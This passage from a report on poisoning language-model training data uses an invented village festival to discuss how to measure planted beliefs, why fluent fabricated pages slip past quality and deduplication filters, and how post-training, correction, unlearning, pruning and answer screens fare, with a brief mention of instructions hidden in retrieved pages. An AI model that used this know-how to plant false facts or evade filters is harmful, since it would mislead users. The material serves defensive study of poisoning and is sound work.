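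| Challenge | "Are you sure? I can't find it in any reference work." | It keeps to its account after two objections |

The critique question needs a short description of the festival, preferably one the model wrote in an earlier run. Slocum and colleagues sometimes got more corrections when they said another model had written the text, so the investigator should use the same wording for every name.

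Testing in separate conversations matters because invented statements can affect a model's later answers. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) placed 100 statements about invented things before a question about a true statement. One of them located a made-up city, Norminsk, in a made-up country. Across 21 open models, the share of true statements that a model accepted before but not after the invented statements were added often exceeded 50%. Statements from familiar fiction, such as one about where Bikini Bottom is, generally had less effect.

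Models can abandon true claims, as that result shows, so the battery needs a control that the earlier tests did not. An investigator should run the same challenges on a real festival that few people have heard of, as well as on the invented controls.

The results should show how many answers were refusals or unclear. Slocum and colleagues left ambiguous answers out of their belief rates, which can make a weak result look strong. If 6 of 20 answers treat the festival as real, 2 deny it and 12 are unclear, the belief rate is 75% without the unclear answers and 30% with them.

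For the challenge, the choice of denominator matters just as much. Sutradhar and Roger divided by all conversations, including those in which the model never asserted the fact. A second rate separates reluctance to assert the festival from willingness to retreat:

hold rate = conversations that still assert the festival after both objections / conversations that asserted it at first

Suppose the battery gives the following results, each out of 20 runs:

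| Test | Lantern Weighing | Average invented control | Little-known real festival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the festival when given its name | 16 | 9 | 18 |
| Recalls its most distinctive detail | 12 | 0 | 14 |
| Includes it in a calendar for its village | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Still asserts it after two objections | 5 | 3 | 9 |

The 12 answers about bread are strong evidence that the model trained on the planted text. But it rarely connected Quennock with the festival when the question didn't name the festival, though it often made the equivalent connection for the real festival. It has probably learned to describe the invented festival without connecting it to much else.

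The hold rates are 5/16 (31%) for the Lantern Weighing, which is the planted festival, 3/9 (33%) for the invented controls and 9/18 (50%) for the real festival. This model gives way easily in general, and its hold rate is no higher for the planted festival than for one it made up on the spot. The samples are too small to show that the rate is higher for the real festival. A user is likely to get a false answer when asking about the Lantern Weighing by name, but probably not when asking for an October calendar.

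Other combinations call for different readings:

- If the model uses the festival in tasks but rejects it in the critique, its knowledge resembles the inverse cube law of gravity. Users would still be at risk, because few of them ask a chatbot to criticise its own answer.
- If it defends the festival but gives different details each time, it may be stubborn about anything it has said. The invented controls should then show the same stubbornness.
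- If it accepts the invented controls much more often than an older version did, its ability to recognise invented names may have declined. Spillover from another piece of training could have the same effect, so this result alone doesn't point to the Quennock pages.

### Whether "belief" is the right word

Sutradhar and Roger's behavioural definition of belief has support in philosophy. Slocum and colleagues draw on philosophers who attribute beliefs according to how well those beliefs explain and predict behaviour. In this sense the word is useful shorthand, because someone who knows that a model "believes" cakes bake at 450°F can predict what it will write in a recipe, a program for an oven and a kitchen's safety rules.

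A sceptic would answer that the model has learned only what texts from a certain imaginary world look like, and that its answers come from habit, without anything like a person's conviction. The gravity case supports this view, since someone who believed in the inverse cube law would not use it in one answer and call it an error in the next. Internal measurements can't rule the view out. A probe finds a pattern that correlates with truth in the examples used to train it, but the pattern could reflect something else, such as how normal a statement sounds.

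Slocum and colleagues tested one version of this objection, that the model is playing a role. They instructed an unmodified model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when they also asked it to examine its own reasoning. In scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm, the pretending model stopped asserting subtle falsehoods and false accounts of past events much more often than models trained on documents did. The trained models were therefore doing something other than following an instruction to pretend. Whether that amounts to belief depends on how belief is defined, and Dies and colleagues note that researchers still lack agreed criteria. In their own work, they count a model as believing a statement if it selects "the statement is true" from three options, which is a much weaker standard than requiring it to maintain the statement through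 a four-turn argument.

Training can also raise a model's score on a measure of belief without changing the belief itself. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for acting on a false fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. Its belief rate rose, but they warn that it may only have learned not to mention the prompt.

An investigator can avoid much of this dispute by reporting each test separately. A developer learns more from "The model described the festival in 16 of 20 runs and included it in 2 of 20 calendars" than from "the model believes in the Lantern Weighing", and a sceptic can accept the first statement too.

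## Preventing and removing invented knowledge

A developer whose model describes the Lantern Weighing in 16 of 20 runs has to repair that model and keep the festival out of the next one. Keeping it out would take less work, because undoing poisoned pretraining may require training a new model from scratch, as Graf and colleagues point out. However, the filters developers already use do little against a well-written invention, and most of the better filters are still proposals.

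### Why quality filters miss a fluent invention

Standard filters screen for signs of bad writing, but a false page can be well written. Zhang and colleagues expect their false comparisons of products and places to pass most filters because the text is ordinary English with no stray web code. A filter for text that a model predicts poorly might catch their gibberish, and a toxicity filter might catch some of their harmful dialogues. A description of an invented village festival is neither hard to predict nor toxic, so neither filter would catch it. People can't check a whole training corpus by reading it, and Zhang and colleagues warn that stricter rules can erase the experiences of marginalised groups.

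Graf and colleagues report that the comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed the quality filter with a score of about 0.003, almost 300 times the threshold of 0.00001 for that topic.

Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, tested whether text about invented things can be detected from its wording. They had a language model write documents about the Heritage Pie, an invented Argentine dessert of pheasant, okra and papaya. For short sequences of tokens, they recorded how often each one occurred in the training text and how predictable it was to an open model. Random strings and copied template text differed clearly from ordinary web text, but the documents about the pie closely matched it. A filter strict enough to remove them would also have discarded a large part of the corpus.

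### Filtering by copies, comments and origins

Other filters ignore the quality of the writing and look at where a text came from or what it resembles.

| Filter | What it could stop | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Reprints and copied pages | Little, since developers already do it | Misses retellings in other words |
| Comment-aware extraction | Claims in readers' comments | Useful discussions, including readers' corrections | Misses inventions in a page's main text |
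| Provenance filter | Text from pages where anyone can post | Honest pages with open comment forms | Misses pages whose owner made up the story |
| Comparing page snapshots | Comments added between two crawls | Extra storage, and false alarms on busy forums | Misses pages that were false from the start |
| Tracing pages to one origin | Many retellings of a single account | Real news that only one source has reported | Misses rewrites that add new details |

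Cui and colleagues tested the removal of duplicates by adding 25 documents about the pie to 10 million tokens of web text. A common filter for near-copies compares documents by the number of edits that would turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer document)

One filter treats two documents as duplicates if their similarity is above 0.8, but the most similar pair of documents about the Heritage Pie reached only 0.48. A second filter, for exact copies, looked for long shared passages, but the longest phrase the documents shared was "The Heritage Pie is a". The second filter removed about half of 25 identical template texts. Differently worded pages about the Lantern Weighing would probably get through both filters too.

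Graf and colleagues propose the three filters in the middle of the table but don't test them. Extraction software could remove comments before processing a page, or hold them to separate standards of quality and age. Either approach would deal with the two forum comments about the festival, but not the village website. A provenance filter could give less weight to pages with open comment forms instead of deleting them, which would harm honest sites less.

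Website owners could also help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast one visitor can post, and flagging repetitive comments. Graf and colleagues found WordPress, a program for running websites, on 85.2% of the pages with comment systems that they counted. A change to its default settings could therefore reach many sites at once, but model developers don't control those settings.

Tracing pages to a common origin is the method best suited to an invented festival, but little evidence supports it. It helped in the simulated news stream of Metales and colleagues, but the small model still learned about half of the false claims. Nobody appears to have published a similar test on a full pretraining corpus.

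A developer could look for names that are new to the corpus and check whether all the pages about each one trace to a single site. This check would flag Quennock, but it would also flag a real hamlet with one website or a newly discovered species, so deleting everything it flags would remove true information. Keeping one page per origin would be safer. It would reduce the 30 pages about the Lantern Weighing to one, which a model would probably forget, and the developer wouldn't have to decide whether the festival exists.

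### What post-training removes

Developers post-train their models anyway, so it takes no extra work if this also removes planted knowledge. Graf and colleagues measured how much planted knowledge this removes by fine-tuning their models on chat and safety examples that contained no planted text. The table shows the models' bias toward the favoured company, in percentage points, before and after fine-tuning, with the share that remained in brackets.

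| Model size | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 (60%) | 9.5 → 5.5 (58%) | 18.6 → 7.4 (40%) |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 (66%) | 16.0 → 5.3 (33%) | 20.1 → 5.6 (28%) |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 (65%) | 15.1 → 2.9 (19%) | 19.6 → 4.9 (25%) |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 (14%) | 17.6 → 2.7 (15%) | 20.7 → 0.9 (4%) |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 (21%) | 18.7 → 3.3 (18%) | 19.0 → 2.6 (14%) |

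At the highest rate, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and under 15% in the two largest. At the lower rates, the two largest models kept between 14% and 21%. The largest model's remaining shift was 2 or 3 points whether 0.001% or 0.1% of its pretraining text had been planted. That is only one or two of the 60 test comparisons, so it may be little more than noise.

The format of the planted text also mattered. All the figures in the table come from text laid out as a chatbot conversation. When Graf and colleagues planted the same kind of claim at the highest rate but without any labels, the two largest models shifted by only 0.1 and −0.3 points after fine-tuning. Ordinary web pages look more like this unlabelled text.

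Zhang and colleagues' result was less reassuring, because the planted preferences in their models were still measurable after two rounds of post-training, first on example replies and then with DPO. A larger dose doesn't explain the difference, since their models trained on far fewer planted tokens per pair than Graf and colleagues' largest model did at the same rate.

The disagreement may come partly from different definitions of persistence. Zhang and colleagues call an effect persistent if there is any measurable difference from a clean model. By that standard, the small shifts that remain in the table might count. They also tested 100 pairs with ten new questions each, so they could detect a small shift more reliably than a test with 60 comparisons.

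The training text also differed. Zhang and colleagues planted only dialogues, in the formats of five existing chatbots, and results from Graf and colleagues suggest that what models learn from dialogues survives fine-tuning better than what they learn from plain text. The two teams also fine-tuned on different examples. If one set taught models to give balanced answers about rival brands, the measured preference would shrink even if the models had forgotten nothing.

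The role of model size is still unclear. Graf and colleagues found that less of the effect remained in larger models, whereas Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern. To explain the disagreement, an experiment would have to vary size, format and fine-tuning data separately.

Both teams planted claims about real things, whereas Cui and colleagues used an invented one, the Heritage Pie. They continued the pretraining of OLMo-7B on 100 million tokens of ordinary text mixed with 1,000 documents about the pie, then fine-tuned it on TriviaQA, a collection of general knowledge questions. The model still showed evidence of having learned about the pie after fine-tuning. Its score on a statistical test, where anything below −1.7 counts as evidence of learning, was −5.4 before fine-tuning and −4.6 after it.

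The model was more likely to retain what it had learned about the pie because the documents about it came at the very end of pretraining and trivia questions give a model practice in recalling facts. Even so, a developer can't assume that post-training will remove an invented festival, and should run the tests for the Lantern Weighing on the finished assistant as well as on the pretrained model.

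### Training on corrections

If the finished assistant still describes the festival, the simplest fix is more training. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) taught models false capital cities, such as Berlin for France, and then compared two ways to correct the errors.

They tested the models with direct questions and with a game called Guess the Capital. In the game, a fixed rule has to pick a country's capital from eight cards using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. The rule can tolerate one wrong answer. Because the rule never changes, a different pick can only come from different answers.

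Even before any repair, results on the direct questions poorly predicted results in the game. After training on 1,000 false statements about each capital, eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons. In the game, the rule picked the false capital based on their answers only 2.7% to 21.3% of the time.

Further training on other text did not remove the false capitals from one of the models. After 2,048 more updates on text that left out the affected countries, the model gave the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121.

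Training models on the true capitals corrected their direct answers but could ruin their performance in the game. In one experiment, the corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than picking a card at random (12.5%). Models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% in the game after the same training.

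The false capitals had no hidden influence on the corrected models' answers. On 696 of 825 boards, a model preferred the true capital in all five direct wordings and the rule still picked a wrong card, but it picked the false capital on only 25 boards. The yes-or-no answers had become almost useless, because the models answered "true" about as often when that was right (50.1% of questions) as when it was wrong (49.0%).

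This damage is severe, but the evidence for it comes from only three runs with one model, in which the false statements had replaced the true ones in the training text. When Tian and Rizoiu added false statements beside the true ones instead, game accuracy after correction fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. In Llama and Gemma models, correction also harmed versions that had never learned the false capitals, so the extra training itself caused at least part of the damage. A developer who corrects a model should put an unaffected copy through the same training for comparison.

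Tian and Rizoiu also studied real misinformation, although they didn't try to repair the models that had learned it. During the bushfires of 2019–20, police in New South Wales took legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts falsely reported that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The researchers trained separate models on the false posts, on corrected versions of them and on neutral text, then asked each model for summaries and briefings about the fires.

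| Training text | Answers that mention arrests for arson |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183. In a separate test on the number of people charged, replies with 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48 as training continued. The researchers also checked whether each reply would lead to the right decision about whether the number was above 50 or 100. Wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 of 96, because the models still gave numbers that were far too high. Models trained on neutral text also produced 68 wrong decisions, so the false posts explain only some of the errors.

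A developer who checks a repaired model only for "loaves of bread" could make the same mistake as someone who searches the briefings for "183". The model may no longer mention the bread but still direct visitors to a procession in Quennock.

An invented festival is also harder to correct than a false capital, because no true answer can replace it. Documents correcting it would have to state that the Lantern Weighing doesn't exist. They might teach the model to reply that the festival is a hoax, but each one would also make the name more familiar. The experiments with capitals can't show which effect would be stronger.

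### Unlearning and pruning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain text, without retraining it from scratch. In a simple version, the developer reverses the usual training procedure on the planted pages, making each token slightly less probable. This could suppress the exact sentences from the village website but leave the model able to make the same claims in other words, or it could make the model worse at describing real festivals. A lower log probability for the original sentences therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped presenting the invented festival as real. The developer needs to repeat the tests for belief depth and also ask the model about real festivals.

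Pruning discards some of the changes that training made to a model's weights. Sun and colleagues (2024) used it to remove their false paragraphs, such as the one about mammals arriving on Earth, while PaLM-8B was still being fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. Every 500 steps, they kept only the largest changes since the last check:

new weights = weights 500 steps earlier + mask × change since then

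The mask is 1 for the changes to keep and 0 for all others. At the end, the researchers applied the same cut to the total change over the run. Keeping 15% of the changes almost completely erased the false paragraphs and had little effect on the fine-tuning task. This held when they varied the density of false paragraphs in the training data by a factor of 32.

The method probably works because the false paragraphs and the ordinary instructions changed the model in different ways. The two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of 0.003, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The changes from two successive blocks of training on the false text had a similarity of 0.88. If ordinary examples caused most of the largest changes, keeping only the largest changes would discard much of what the model had learned from the false text.

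Sun and colleagues (2025) later found that the same cut had the opposite result. Keeping the largest 15% of changes in PaLM-2 preserved both the model's memory of a text and the spillover into other answers. Discarding the largest 8% suppressed the spillover but not the memory, and discarding 4% had little effect on either.

The amount of false text may explain the contradiction. In the later experiments, the new text was one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches. The changes it caused could easily have been among the largest. If so, keeping the largest changes removes an invention only when the invention makes up a small part of the training.

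Pruning requires a copy of the model from before it trained on the invention. A developer who fine-tunes a model on new web text can save a copy first and prune as a precaution. Pruning is much less practical for an invented festival that a model learned about partway through pretraining, because it would also discard most of what the model learned afterwards.

### Checking answers before users see them

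A developer can also check each answer against outside information instead of changing the model's weights. Web search is the fastest option once someone has exposed an invention, because a chatbot can find the report exposing it without any new training. Until then, search can make the problem worse. For example, the only pages it will find about the Lantern Weighing are the planted ones. Most of the search services that Liu and colleagues tested cited a concept the researchers had invented.

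Search also exposes a chatbot to instructions hidden in the pages it reads. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes this risk as often more pressing than poisoned training data for systems that retrieve documents, and recommends checking where retrieved content comes from. The same check would help with planted facts. A chatbot could look for a source about Quennock that doesn't trace back to the village website. If it found none, it could reply that it can't confirm the festival, though it would also give that reply about some real festivals that lack independent sources.

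Developers can check a model's statements against curated knowledge instead of the open web. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a screen that does this with a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relationships between them. A medical graph might link a drug to the diseases it treats. If a model states a relationship that the graph doesn't contain, the screen can flag the answer.

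*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the screen had a recall of 91.9%, meaning that it caught that share of the harmful responses. Its F1 score was 85.7%. This score combines recall with precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Together, the two figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one alarm in five was false. A much larger share of alarms would be false in a product where harmful answers are rare. If half of the responses in the test were harmful, the screen flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At the same error rates, if only 1 answer in 100 were harmful, it would flag about 24 harmless answers for every harmful one it caught.

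A developer might still want the screen because standard benchmarks can miss the harm caused by misinformation. The same review reports that when 0.001% of the training data was medical misinformation, harmful responses increased by 4.8%, but benchmark scores didn't change.

Checking against a knowledge graph would probably have caught bixonimania, because a curated list of diseases wouldn't include it. The check would also flag a real disease that doctors had only just described. It is little help with village festivals unless someone maintains a complete list of them.

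### Planting fictitious facts to trace training data

Some people plant invented facts for a legitimate reason. A publisher who suspects that a company trained a model on its articles without permission usually can't inspect the training data. Cui and colleagues designed the Heritage Pie for this situation as a data watermark, a recognisable signal that a publisher adds to its own text and later looks for in a model.

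The researchers first chose a type of thing, such as food or clothing, and had a language model invent a name for it. For each property, a model then listed 50 plausible values, and they drew one at random. These draws produced, for example, a pie from Argentina that contained pheasant. Another model wrote the documents.

Drawing the properties at random makes the later test much stronger than comparing ordinary sentences. Whatever a model tends to guess about an unfamiliar pie, it has only a 1 in 50 chance of matching a country drawn at random from 50. The chance of matching all four properties is 1 in 6.25 million.

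With access to a model's probabilities, the publisher can measure its loss, which is lower when the model finds a sentence easier to predict. Cui and colleagues compared the loss on the true description of the pie with the losses on 1,000 versions that had other randomly chosen properties:

z = (loss on the planted fact − average loss on the other versions) / standard deviation of those losses

A score of −1.7 or lower would occur by chance about 5% of the time. In small models trained from scratch on 100 million tokens, 256 documents were enough to pass this threshold at every document length tested. The signal weakened as the researchers increased the ordinary text to as much as 1 billion tokens, so a publisher can't rely on 256 documents being enough for a commercial model.

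Most companies don't reveal their models' probabilities, so Cui and colleagues also tried asking simple questions. They asked the fine-tuned OLMo-7B about each property of the pie 100 times, and it answered correctly 76.5% of the time on average, with a z-score of 15.78 against randomly chosen answers. A high z-score is evidence of training here because the test counts correct answers instead of measuring loss.

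An investigator can't calculate such exact odds for the Lantern Weighing, because its inventor didn't draw "loaves of bread" from a list. The investigator has to use the control festivals for comparison instead.

Watermarks can also harm people who had no part in the dispute. Cui and colleagues suggest hiding the text from ordinary website visitors, so that only programs copying the page collect it. But the test works only if a model has learned something false, and that model may then recommend the Heritage Pie to someone planning an Argentine dinner. A publisher can limit the harm by choosing a harmless subject and keeping a dated record of the invention. The record would also let anyone who later investigates the pie find out why it was invented.
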